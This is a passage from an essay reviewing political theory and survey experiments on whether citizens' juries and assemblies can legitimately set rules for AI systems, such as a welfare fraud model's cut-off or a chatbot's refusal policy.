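Supporters of mini-publics usually claim that the members resemble the population, because a lottery picked them, and that they judge better than the population, because they have studied the question. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, calls these the mirror claim and the filter claim, and argues that nobody can rely on both to justify giving a mini-public the power to decide.

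If 30% of residents favour the lower cut-off, a good lottery would produce a jury in which about 7 of the 24 members agree with them. Suppose that after hearing evidence for several days, 15 do. They changed their minds because they learned something, which was the reason for holding the jury, but the jury no longer mirrors the residents. If the office says that the jury now knows better, resemblance no longer matters, and Lafont asks why the office shouldn't prefer a panel of experts, add some knowledgeable foreigners, or remove members likely to be biased, as courts do. She also asks why the public should get to vote in elections if uninformed opinion deserves no special hearing.

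The office could instead tell residents that the jurors are people like them, who reached the conclusion the residents would have reached themselves. Lafont replies that this can't be true of everyone when a question is contested. Nine jurors heard the same evidence and still voted for 0.7, and a resident who hasn't studied the question can't know which side she would have joined. If she read the jury's reasons and made up her own mind, she would be trusting her own judgment rather than the jury's. Lafont points out that someone who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty can't also trust the opposite advice from the Chamber of Commerce, and a representative sample includes people who side with each. So people who follow a mini-public without examining its reasons defer blindly to a majority that may not share their values and that they can't remove.

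Lafont also doubts that such shortcuts last. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed putting criminal sentencing under a commission representing experts and the public, so that politicians couldn't exploit a horrible crime to demand harsher punishment. Lafont answers that European politicians would struggle to bring back the death penalty because most Europeans have settled their views on it, whereas informing only the commission would leave everyone else as easy to manipulate as before. Likewise, news of one large benefit fraud could turn residents against a cut-off that only 24 people understand.

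Defenders of mini-publics reply that people can use their judgment about when to defer, as they already do with courts and doctors. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren, whose proposal Lafont mentions, would let citizens decide whether to trust a mini-public's recommendations. A resident could find out who ran the jury, how large the majority was and how the claimants on the jury voted. A vote of 22 to 2 with every claimant in the majority would give her more reason to trust the recommendations than a vote of 15 to 9. Other defenders would hold several mini-publics on the same question, or let citizens challenge the result in a referendum.

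Lafont's later reply to critics, *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, distinguishes political, reflective and informational blind deference. Everyone relies on other people for information, and a resident who checks the jury's margin has at least thought about whether to trust it. But her deference is still blind in the political sense unless she has some control over what the jury decides, such as the power to force a referendum.

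How much this matters depends on whom the mini-public replaces. Lafont mainly objects to proposals that would take decisions away from citizens and their elected representatives. Voters never chose the cut-offs in fraud models or the principles in Claude's constitution, so a jury that replaced analysts or a company's policy team would take no decisions away from them. Lafont accepts that mini-publics might share power with institutions such as courts, which already decide without citizens' approval, and that this might leave a political system no less democratic. That is a good argument for preferring a jury to a policy team, but it falls well short of showing that the public authorised the model.

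Lafont would rather use mini-publics to start public arguments than to end them. If most residents want tough checks but the jury rejects them after hearing the evidence, claimants can use that result to challenge the majority. If residents and jurors both want fewer wrongful investigations and the office does nothing, the result is evidence that the office isn't listening. When the public has no opinion on an issue because it has never heard of it, a mini-public can find out what is at stake and warn everyone else. Lafont's examples are gene editing and trade agreements, but the cut-off in a fraud model would be an equally good one.

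### Which public

A council can draw a jury from its own residents, but a company with chatbot users all over the world has no obvious list to draw from. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A vote can't solve it, because someone would first have to decide who could vote. In *Who Should Decide?*, the philosopher Laura Valentini sets out three proposals. The all-affected principle gives a say to all and only the people a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle gives one to all and only the people subject to it. The affinity principle, which has fewer supporters, gives a say to people who share national, social or cultural ties.

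Suppose a company has to decide whether its chatbot will write attack adverts for election campaigns. If it allows them, a campaign worker in Kenya could ask for one, and thousands of voters who have never used the chatbot could see it. The decision affects those voters and the candidate under attack, but they aren't obviously subject to the company's rule, because it doesn't require them to do anything. The campaign worker is subject to it but has less at stake.

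The all-affected principle includes the voters, which seems right, but it is hard to apply because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends partly on who is deciding. A ban on attack adverts would affect campaigns everywhere, while a ban on adverts in English would make little difference in Brazil. Robert Goodin would therefore include everyone who might be affected by any decision the group could make. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent reading, but that it defeats the principle's original purpose of drawing boundaries. For a widely used chatbot, this reading would include almost everyone on Earth. The paper adds that if people get a say because they have interests at stake, it isn't obvious that everyone should get an equal say.

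The all-subjected principle is narrower, giving a say only to people who are subject to a decision, but its supporters disagree about what being subject means. *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* considers two answers, being legally bound and being coerced, and argues that both pick out the wrong people. For example, a chatbot company's rule about adverts isn't a law, and it coerces the campaign worker only if there is no reasonable alternative to the chatbot, so the voters have no say under either answer. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious problems even with the most credible version of the principle, and suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle. Valentini concludes that neither principle suits every case.

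Even if the public included everyone on Earth, it would be difficult to represent. In an assembly of 100 people drawn at random from the world's population, the UK would have less than one member on average. A community that made up 1% of humanity would have a 37% chance of having no members, and reserving a seat for it would again mean choosing whose values count.

A national welfare model avoids most of these problems, since claimants and taxpayers live under one government and can vote it out. In such cases there is a good argument for leaving the final decision to elected institutions. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on participation in AI, warns that participation cannot replace them on matters such as the coercive enforcement of law, which need a stronger form of legitimacy. But no world parliament exists to make rules for chatbots. Abiri proposes a separate constitution for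 each jurisdiction, which abandons the idea of a single worldwide public. This would work for people who use their own country's models, but it wouldn't protect Kenyan voters from an advert written with a model trained on another country's constitution.

### Who appoints the group and who can ignore it

A group's mandate is the authority someone gives it, including whether its conclusions bind anyone. A company that convenes a panel usually also chooses the question and the briefing material. It might ask the panel how its chatbot should word refusals to give medical advice, when the members would rather discuss whether the chatbot should refuse at all. Similarly, the welfare office could ask its jury to choose between 0.4 and 0.7 and leave out the option of not using a model.

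The company may also keep the right to ignore the panel's recommendations. If it adopts only the ones it likes, even a good idea from the panel becomes a rule only because the company wanted it. An outsider then has little more reason to accept the rule than if the company had written it alone. Critics call the worst cases participation-washing. An advisory panel has more authority if the company promises in advance to publish the panel's recommendations and explain every one it rejects, because outsiders can then judge the explanations.

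*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) proposes a four-step scale for the legitimacy of AI governance arrangements. An arrangement gets the top grade if a legislature authorised it after deliberation and gave public reasons that people with different outlooks could accept. It gets the bottom grade if private actors exercise something like government power without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. A company with an advisory panel would probably stay near the bottom however well the panel deliberated, since nobody outside the company authorised the company or the panel.

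*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes the same problem as power without recognised authorship, meaning that companies set rules for speech and access outside the institutions that the public sees as conferring authority. Because this analysis is about what people recognise as authority, a popular panel could partly solve the problem, but it wouldn't follow that the panel had any right to decide.

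Many writers conclude that the public needs more control. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to decide which harms everyone should accept in exchange for AI's benefits. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed an OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to design methods of public participation. They suggest that better methods might come from outside the industry.

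The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that such participation would not satisfy any demand for legitimacy and would overlap with existing ways of governing. It would also use resources in ways that lead to injustice, create moral oversights of its own, and be the wrong response to the injustices that make people ask for it. Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

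The point about overlap is strong for DWP, which already answers to Parliament and the National Audit Office. Making the department disclose its cut-off and defend it to a committee of MPs might achieve more than a jury. The point about resources is also serious. A jury of 24 that meets for four days takes up 96 days of people's time, and the claimants on it may find that time hardest to give up. *The urban right to AI* (2026) replies that cities already pay to consult residents about physical infrastructure, and that they should weigh the cost of participation against the cost of a harmful system that people don't trust. This argument is convincing for a network of street cameras, which might last for years, but less so for a chatbot that its developer updates every few months.

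Himmelreich's argument is weakest where a private company has power over many people and no public body supervises how it uses that power, because no existing structure then does what participation would do. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common arguments against democratising AI as misconceptions, though they accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

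In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Hélène Landemore, who wrote *Democratic Reason*, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed a citizens' assembly to help slow the development of the most powerful AI systems. The assembly would be independent of both AI companies and national governments. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just agreed that the industry should pace itself, but each company fears that its rivals won't, and the American and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other.

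Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Suppose two developers each get 4 if both slow down. A developer that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gets 0. If a developer thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, so it is the better choice only if *p* is above 75%. Each developer therefore needs assurance that the other will slow down, but neither has to be forced. Landemore and Tang argue that this takes verification and a witness every side believes. Evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds wouldn't reassure a rival government.

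The assembly would be useful in this role if the rivals believed it, even if it had no right to decide for humanity. This helps because independence from governments removes both a conflict of interest and the usual source of a mandate. But the argument depends on the payoffs. If racing against a rival that had slowed down were worth 6, because the lead would be decisive, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, even with a trustworthy witness.

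### From agreed principles to a model's answers

A panel with a proper mandate might agree on a written constitution for a chatbot. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles make public deliberation easier because people can read and debate them, while the choices of paid raters are opaque. But *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) predicts that groups deliberating about principles will agree vaguely on phrases that sound good, such as "good for humanity".

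Clear principles can also leave a case open. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe agree that a model should refuse a request exactly when harm is likely and refusing would prevent it. They consider a request for instructions on picking a common type of lock.

| | Is harm likely? | Would refusing prevent it? | Should the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
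| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each person's answers are consistent. The same discussion among these three people therefore supports two opposite models. A model trained on the group's reasons will learn that harm is likely and that refusing would prevent it, so it will refuse, while a model trained on the group's verdicts will answer.

This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a sharper example. Three employees will give up a pay rise to buy a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different claim, so two out of three accept each claim, yet all three oppose giving up the pay rise. A decision based on the majority view of each claim would therefore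 have no supporters.

Adding people can make the conflict more likely. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each had an independent 50% chance of accepting each premise, 6 of the 64 equally likely patterns of answers, about 9%, would produce the conflict. In a very large group, the probability approaches 25%, because majorities would accept both premises a quarter of the time, but only about a quarter of the members would accept both themselves.

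A better voting rule wouldn't solve the problem either. List and Pettit prove that no rule can meet all of the following conditions:

1. It works whatever consistent views the members hold.
2. It gives every member equal weight.
3. It treats every proposition in the same way.
4. It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views, including whatever follows logically from them.

An example with three people shows why. Under the second and third conditions, whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it. In the table, two people accept each premise, but only Ana accepts that both are true, and the other two deny it. If two supporters are enough, the group accepts each premise and also denies that both are true, which is a contradiction. If two aren't enough, the group can't deny that both are true, so to have a complete set of views it must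 accept that they are. It must then also accept each premise, but two supporters aren't enough for that.

The group therefore has to give something up, and List connects this choice to two views of legitimacy in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*. On one view, a group needs to agree only on what to do, and its members can keep their reasons private. Legislators might all vote to protect a natural habitat even though they would vote down every proposed reason for doing so. On the other view, the group must also decide on reasons that it can defend in public. Gutmann and Thompson's argument about respect favours the second view, because people should be able to learn why a model refuses to help them.

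That suggests training the model on the group's reasons, but then members have a motive to misreport them. Ben doesn't want the model to refuse. If he says that harm is unlikely, which he doesn't believe, only Ana will still support the premise that harm is likely, and the model will answer the request.

The best response is probably to tell the group about the conflict. List and Pettit point out that a group can also become consistent by giving up a premise, and Ana, Ben and Chloe might decide on reflection that refusing wouldn't prevent much harm when lock-picking guides are easy to find. But organisers can tell the group about a conflict only if they look for one. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a way to find a related kind of gap. Researchers apply the same constitution in several ways, such as letting a language model judge, taking a majority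 vote among the principles or following the most accurate principle that applies. When the methods give different answers, the constitution hasn't settled how to combine its principles, so the answer depends on the method. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly notes that someone has to choose a constitution's tie-breakers.

*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* proposes having a language model generate examples of how each principle might apply, so that participants know more about what they are choosing. Some gaps in the principles will remain, and developers may want them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes a passage from Anthropic's 2026 constitution explaining that clear rules are predictable but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw, whereas judgment can adapt. But when a constitution leaves more to a model's judgment, the people who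 wrote it have decided less.

### People who still disagree

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, ask what reason someone could have to accept an AI system's decision that she reasonably thinks is wrong. She might have a moral-epistemic reason if the system is likely to know better than she does, as a surgeon would. She might have a political reason if the decision came from a fair democratic procedure, like an election her side lost. They argue that training a model on crowdsourced moral judgments, human ratings or a constitution gives her neither reason.

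They argue against the moral-epistemic reason by comparing moral judgment with face recognition. A system trained on ordinary people's labels can learn to identify blurred faces that no person could, and researchers can verify this with photographs of known people. Nobody can check a contested moral judgment in that way. If most people in a society wrongly favour the young over the old, a model trained on their judgments will learn the same prejudice, and more data won't correct it.

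Schuster and Kilov use criminal sentencing to argue against the political reason. Suppose people deliberate and vote for a constitution that requires a model to put the common good first, attend to the needs of marginalised communities and correct historical injustices. They also choose the training examples. The model then recommends long prison sentences for minor drug offences, perhaps because it has learned to rank the common good above the other two aims. Schuster and Kilov grant that the vote may give participants a reason to accept the principles, but deny that it gives participants a reason to accept the prison sentences, because they couldn't foresee what the model would learn and can't fully understand it afterwards.

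Voters can't foresee how courts will apply a new law either, yet most people think the law's democratic origin gives them some reason to accept the rulings. The difference is that judges must explain their rulings and higher courts can overturn them. So the example is better evidence that a model needs supervision after its principles are chosen than that choosing them democratically achieves nothing. Schuster and Kilov themselves propose such supervision. They observe that people accept many decisions by unelected officials because elected bodies oversee the officials and the officials can give reasonable justifications, which people can contest. They want the same for AI systems, and they require that the reasons a system gives be the ones that actually produced its decision.

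Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, object that Schuster and Kilov confuse choosing a model's values with building them into the model. Training on ratings or a constitution builds values in, and either experts or the public could choose which values to use. The distinction is correct, but it doesn't resolve the problem in the sentencing example. There, the public chose the principles, and the problem arose when training turned them into decisions.

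Steingrüber and Baum also examine why the choice should be democratic in the first place. They think the most promising reason is that alignment, the process of fitting a model to chosen values, might otherwise coerce people illegitimately. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its developers think eating meat is wrong. They have restricted what the user can do, according to a standard that she rejects and that they can't prove correct. Perhaps a democratic procedure could justify the restriction. For this argument to succeed, its supporters must establish four claims:

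1. A model's values can coerce the people who use it.
2. That coercion would be unjustified without a democratic procedure.
3. A democratic procedure would justify it.
4. Leaving the choice to experts couldn't prevent illegitimate coercion.

Steingrüber and Baum see problems with all four. The assistant doesn't coerce the user if she can easily buy meat herself or switch to another assistant, any more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers. It might coerce her if it became the standard way to shop. Democratic procedures also rest on values, such as equal votes and inclusive discussion, which some people may reasonably reject, and a vote can't justify its own rules. People who disagree deeply may agree only on rules too weak to regulate a model, and adding stricter rules would again coerce those who object to them.

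Experts might also justify their decisions by maximising expected choiceworthiness, a rule for acting under moral uncertainty that Steingrüber and Baum mention. They would give each moral view a probability, multiply it by how good or bad an action is on that view, and add up the results. Suppose refusing a request counts as 0, and experts give a 70% probability to a view on which answering is worth +10 and 30% to a view on which it is worth −30. The total for answering is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so the model should refuse. If answering were worth −20 on the second view, the total would be +1 and the model should answer. Somebody has to choose these numbers and put both views on a common scale, and a user who disagreed with the experts' values could just as reasonably disagree with their numbers.

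The simplest way to avoid coercion is to let people choose between models with different values. That would solve the problem with the shopping assistant but not the one with attack adverts, because the campaign worker would choose a model that writes the adverts and the voters would have no choice. It wouldn't help benefit claimants either, because they can't take their claims to a rival department. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) notes that a foundation model's basic safety rules require a single decision for a broad constituency. User choice works best for values that mostly affect the user, but many of the hardest questions are about harm to other people.

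Steingrüber and Baum suggest that some uses of AI may need both expert judgment and public participation, along with safeguards against monopolies. For example, the public could identify the considerations that matter, and experts could add any that were missing. *The urban right to AI* proposes that residents set a system's aims, limits and acceptable risks, and that experts work within them. The welfare office could divide the choice of a cut-off in this way, with the jury deciding how bad a wrongful investigation is compared with a missed fraud, and analysts working out the cut-off from that and checking that the model's scores are accurate probabilities. The division isn't always clean, because some choices that look technical, such as counting every refused payment as a fraud, also affect who comes under suspicion.

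The claimant would also need ways to contest the result. An appeal could correct a mistake in her own case, but it couldn't change how many honest people the office is willing to investigate. To change that, she would need a way to reopen the jury's decision, such as a fixed date for a new jury or a set number of complaints that triggers one. If investigations turned out to take three weeks, a later jury might judge them more harmful and raise the cut-off.

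## Survey experiments on citizens' assemblies and the wider public

A jury may give the woman under investigation good reason to accept the cut-off of 0.4 and still fail to convince her. Researchers mostly use vignette experiments to study perceived legitimacy, here meaning whether people accept decisions more readily after a mini-public. Survey respondents read a short description of a decision, with some details randomly varied, and then rate it. To test the welfare jury, a researcher could tell 500 people that analysts chose 0.4, and another 500 that a jury of residents recommended 0.4 and the office adopted it. Everyone would then rate how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the cut-off.

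Each participant reads a randomly assigned version, so the two groups should be alike on average in their politics, their education and their opinion of benefit claimants. If their ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the jury must be the cause. The cut-off is the same in both versions, so the difference can't be due to the jury choosing a better one. Also, nobody in either group sat on the jury. Members of real mini-publics agreed to attend, spent days on the question and met people who listened to them, so their approval is weak evidence of how outsiders will react.

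Several of these experiments study only people who disagree with the decision, because people who get what they want tend to call the process fair however the decision was made. The researchers first ask respondents for their opinions and then describe a decision that goes against those opinions.

### Whether a fair process makes up for losing

The American psychologist Tom Tyler is the best-known defender of the theory of procedural justice, which holds that people judge an authority largely by how it treats them. According to the theory, if an authority lets people speak, applies its rules consistently and shows them respect, they feel obliged to accept even a decision they dislike. Having someone else speak for them can be enough, as when a lawyer speaks for a defendant. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, suggest that outsiders may see the members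 of a mini-public in a similar way, as ordinary citizens who speak for them. Outsiders may also see the government's effort to hold a mini-public as a sign that it cares what citizens think.

Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, accept much of this theory but think it makes governments too hopeful. A procedure changes how fair people think the process was, which in turn changes how willing they are to accept the result. Suppose a jury raises a claimant's fairness rating by 1 point out of 10, and each extra point makes her 0.5 points more willing to accept the decision. The jury then adds 0.5 points of acceptance. A decision in her favour might directly add 2 points. It might also raise her fairness rating by 1 point, because people tend to find a process fairer when they win, and that adds another 0.5. Winning then adds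 2.5 points, five times as much as the jury.

The actual gap was smaller than in this invented example, but consistent. Esaiasson's team ran 27 experiments in Sweden, mostly with high school students. In 18 of them, people read about decisions such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes about $290 each to spend on a party or donate to Doctors Without Borders, and randomly assigned how each class would decide. Getting the preferred outcome affected acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did, even when the procedure was a direct vote, probably the most effective one available to a government. In one experiment, choosing representatives by lottery instead of election made no clear difference to how fair pupils thought the process was. A further experiment with 1,001 Swedish adults, about a local ban on begging, had similar overall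 results.

Esaiasson and colleagues conclude that governments have little to gain from better procedures. But a government can't give everyone the outcome they want. If it chooses a cut-off of 0.4, people who wanted 0.7 will be disappointed, and vice versa, so even a small gain from better procedures among the losing side could be useful.

### Advice that a government ignores

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, looked for such a gain among 1,309 people in Ireland, where most voters know roughly what a citizens' assembly is. Respondents said whether they wanted a universal basic income of €200 a week, and then read that the country had made the decision they opposed. Some versions had no assembly, and in the others the final decision either followed an assembly's recommendation or went against it. Parliament made the final decision in half the versions, and voters made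 it by referendum in the rest.

In Van Dijk and Lefevere's experiment, 3,102 respondents in Flanders, Belgium, read about a government with an extra €10 million to spend on transport. In three versions, a mini-public of 50 citizens recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In the comparison versions, the government decided without a mini-public. The table shows the changes relative to the government deciding without a mini-public.

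| Experiment and scale | What happened to the advice | Perceived fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 0 to 10 | Followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Ireland, 0 to 10 | Ignored | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Belgium, 1 to 7 | Followed | +0.64 | +0.45 |
| Belgium, 1 to 7 | Ignored | −0.64 | −0.53 |

In both countries, the mini-public made people more willing to accept the decision only if the authorities followed its recommendations. In Ireland, ignoring the recommendations left people no less willing to accept the decision than if there had been no assembly, whereas in Belgium it reduced their willingness by about as much as following the recommendations increased it.

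The comparison groups may explain part of this. All the Irish respondents first read that the country could refer the question to a citizens' assembly, so those in the group without one knew that an assembly had been possible but was not held. The Belgian comparison group read nothing about mini-publics. If the Irish comparison group was already a little disappointed, an ignored assembly would look better by comparison. Irish voters have also seen some real assemblies' proposals come to nothing, such as one for fixed-term parliaments, and may be less surprised when an assembly is ignored.

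The Irish result is also harder to interpret because every respondent lost. An assembly whose advice prevailed had therefore recommended against what the respondent wanted, while an ignored assembly had taken the respondent's side. People may have accepted the decision because parliament had listened to citizens, or because a group of ordinary people had studied the question and disagreed with them. Germann and colleagues found that respondents changed their minds about basic income at similar rates in all versions of the experiment. That counts against the second explanation, although someone can become less sure of an opinion without giving it up. In the Belgian experiment, a computer drew the transport measures at random, so whether the government followed the advice was unrelated to the respondent's preferences. The Belgian result is therefore better evidence that people care about the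 government's response.

Governments often adopt only some of a mini-public's recommendations. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD count of 55 mini-publics, in which authorities carried out all the recommendations in about four cases out of ten, some in five and none in one. The French government rejected 53% of the proposals from its Citizens' Convention for Climate and changed or weakened another 37%. When the Belgian respondents read that the government had adopted one measure out of two, their ratings were 0.15 to 0.32 points lower than without a mini-public. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, but it is worrying for anyone who holds a mini-public to win support and plans to adopt only the recommendations they like.

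In Ireland, holding a referendum raised fairness ratings by about 1.5 points and acceptance by about 1.1, more than holding an assembly did. People may prefer a procedure that gives everyone a say, which fits Saward's suspicion that much of the legitimacy credited to deliberation comes from voting. Holding an assembly raised ratings of the decision only among respondents with little trust in politicians.

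### Members, methods and reasons

These results do not show what people like about mini-publics. People might value the deliberation, the members' resemblance to the population, or the reasons the members give.

Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* tested whether a mini-public's resemblance to the population affects how legitimate people think a decision is. Each of 1,308 people in Ireland read that parliament had followed a mini-public's advice and decided against their view on basic income. Some read that the mini-public closely mirrored the adult population. Others read by how many percentage points it overrepresented either university graduates or people who had initially held the opposite view to the respondent's.

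A mini-public that mirrored the population raised both fairness ratings and acceptance by about 0.6 standard deviations, a large effect for a few sentences of text. Biased membership reduced the gain considerably:

| Membership | Share of the fairness gain that remained | Share of the acceptance gain that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points too many graduates | about 50% | about 30% |
| 5 points too many opponents | about 50% | about 50% |
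| 20 points too many graduates | about 40% | about 30% |
| 20 points too many opponents | none | none |

The mini-public in which opponents were overrepresented by 20 points still heard from experts and discussed the question at length, but respondents gave it no more credit than they gave parliament alone. If they had expected deliberation to change members' minds, the members' starting opinions should have mattered less to them. Their reaction is still reasonable, because when a group recommends what it already leaned towards, its recommendation is weaker evidence of what a fair sample would have concluded.

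A bias of 5 percentage points is hard to avoid. If the population is evenly divided, a purely random jury of 24 has a 54% chance of over-representing one side by at least that much, and an assembly of 100 has a 37% chance. Organisers could balance the membership by opinion, but Germann notes that they rarely do. Most outsiders never learn about such biases. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had too many middle-class and highly educated members, and the Irish media hardly discussed it. Organisers who publish an honest account of the membership may therefore lose approval that they would have kept through secrecy, even though secrecy gives outsiders less reason to accept the result.

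Other researchers have found that describing a good procedure has almost no effect on trust. In *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, Már and Gastil (2021) studied the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small panel examines a ballot measure and writes a one-page statement for voters. They surveyed people in Oregon, Massachusetts and California before the 2018 elections. A quarter of respondents would trust a mini-public to make decisions for the wider public, 39% would not, and the rest were unsure. Black, Hispanic and other non-white respondents trusted mini-publics slightly more than white respondents did, and poorer people slightly more than richer ones. Már and Gastil had expected minorities to trust them less, for much the same reasons that Lynn Sanders gave for thinking deliberation favours the advantaged.

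In California, 554 people read a panel's statement along with a description that either did or did not mention each of four details: random selection, four days of discussion, independent experts, and advocates for and against the measure. None of these details increased trust in mini-publics, and mentioning the advocates reduced it by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. That reduction may be a fluke, because with four independent tests there is a 19% chance that at least one would look significant even if none of the details mattered.

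In *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025) surveyed 2,992 people about a 33-member jury that advised Finland's environment ministry on climate policy in 2021. Respondents read different combinations of four facts about the jury. Reading that university researchers had organised it, that its members reflected the whole population, or that they had questioned experts made no difference to overall trust. Reading that the members reflected the whole population did make respondents more confident that the jury represented diverse views and would influence politicians.

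The fourth fact, an excerpt from the jury's recommendations with reasons, did increase overall trust. Average trust rose by only about 0.3 points out of 10, and the excerpt accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust between respondents, although Himmelroos and colleagues call the effect very large. They also suggest that the excerpt reassured people sceptical of climate policy, though the difference between sceptics and supporters was not statistically significant.

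It isn't clear that the reasons increased trust in the jury. In the excerpt, the jury supported lower taxes and other incentives for climate-friendly food and opposed artificially raising the price of any food. Some readers may have trusted the jury more because they liked what it recommended. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show people the same recommendation with and without its reasons, preferably an unpopular recommendation such as a tax on meat.

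*Deliberative, Representative, or Both?* (Graham, 2026) compared citizens' assemblies with the other ways politicians get advice, in an experiment with 2,376 respondents and 42 policy issues. Respondents saw decisions as more legitimate when politicians consulted an assembly than when they took no outside advice, but experts and written consultations produced larger gains. The only other sources that raised perceived legitimacy were public meetings and interest groups, while opinion polls lowered it. The results did not differ noticeably between descriptions that emphasised an assembly's deliberation, its resemblance to the population, or both.

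This is hard to reconcile with the Belgian experiment, in which following a mini-public's advice scored higher on fairness and acceptance than even consulting experts and interest groups. The article that respondents read said the government had adopted the mini-public's measures, but in the consultation version it said only that a consultation had taken place. Respondents may have been rewarding the government for visibly doing what somebody asked.

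Graham also found that advice made a decision seem more legitimate mainly to people who disliked it, but did not make those people more willing to accept it. The Irish and Belgian experiments on ignored advice likewise found bigger changes in fairness ratings than in acceptance. This fits Esaiasson's two steps, because part of any effect is lost between thinking a process fair and accepting its result. An office therefore can't assume it has losers' consent just because people call its jury fair.

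Germann found that an assembly's resemblance to the population matters a great deal, while three other experiments found that describing it adds little or nothing to overall trust. The difference may arise because Germann's respondents read exactly how far the membership was from the population, whereas the phrase "randomly selected" doesn't tell people how the membership turned out. People may assume that a citizens' assembly is roughly representative and change their minds only when they learn otherwise. If so, a representative membership would prevent a loss of trust without increasing trust much.

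There is less evidence that deliberation itself increases trust. Mentioning four days of discussion, hearings with experts, or an emphasis on deliberation did not increase overall trust. People who watched a jury at work might react differently, since a sentence in a survey conveys little of what happens over several days. Still, people who only read about a jury seem to care least about deliberation, the feature Manin and Cohen consider most important. This doesn't refute Manin and Cohen, who were writing about normative legitimacy.

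A mini-public can also influence people who don't trust it. In Oregon, 54% of those who read only the official voters' pamphlet supported a housing measure and 27% opposed it. Among those who also read the panel's statement, 36% supported it and 49% opposed it. In California the statement had a smaller effect and raised support, again towards the panel's own view, and in Massachusetts it improved people's knowledge without changing their votes. Már and Gastil found no sign that these effects depended on trust in mini-publics. This is some reassurance against Lafont's worry about blind deference, because people who distrust a panel but learn from its statement are presumably judging the statement's content.

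### What would have to be true of models

None of these experiments involved an AI system. The Swedish school classes decided what to do with real money, but respondents in the other experiments only read about decisions and rated them within minutes. Those decisions were invented, except in Finland and the American states. Van Dijk and Lefevere leave open how long the effects last. Even by the end of the survey in the first Irish experiment, 40% of respondents couldn't correctly recall the final decision, although the main results were similar among those who remembered everything.

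The results would apply to models only if people knew that a deliberation had taken place. Survey respondents are all told about it, but a claimant sees only a delayed payment and a chatbot's user sees only a refusal. If a jury made those who heard of it more willing to accept a cut-off by 0.58 points out of 10, the size of the effect in Ireland, and only one claimant in ten heard of it, the average gain would be about 0.06 points.

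People would also have to be able to tell whether the developer followed the advice. It is much harder to see whether a company has trained a chatbot to respect a panel's principle about privacy than whether a country has introduced a basic income, because the company could adopt the principle's wording and still end up with a model that behaves differently. Outsiders might then give the company credit it hasn't earned, or assume that it ignored the panel and react as the Belgians did.

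The gains in Ireland came from people who distrust politicians, and an assembly gives them something other than politicians to rely on. A company's panel would need to have the same effect on people who distrust the company. That seems less likely if the company chose the members and the question, and none of these experiments tested this.

Another difference is that models apply a policy to individuals. Esaiasson and colleagues point out that most research on procedural justice concerns decisions about one person, such as refusing a building permit, and suggest that procedures may matter less when a policy affects many people at once. The 0.4 cut-off is a policy, but it leads to an investigation of one woman. She may care more about whether the caseworker listens to her than about who chose the cut-off, and a jury can't do much about how the caseworker treats her.

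Finally, each vignette describes one decision, while developers keep changing their models. Germann and colleagues warn that repeatedly overruling mini-publics could cause a backlash even if doing so once does not. A company that consults a panel once and then updates its chatbot every few months could depart from the panel's advice with each update.

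## Survey experiments on participation in algorithms and content moderation

A claimant may like the idea of a jury choosing a model's cut-off but care more about whether the model works. Several research teams have therefore run experiments about algorithms themselves, such as systems that predict burglaries or remove Facebook posts. These experiments vary who had some say over the system or its decisions, along with other things people might care about, and compare the effects, but they rarely describe a mini-public.

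### What people would give up for a say

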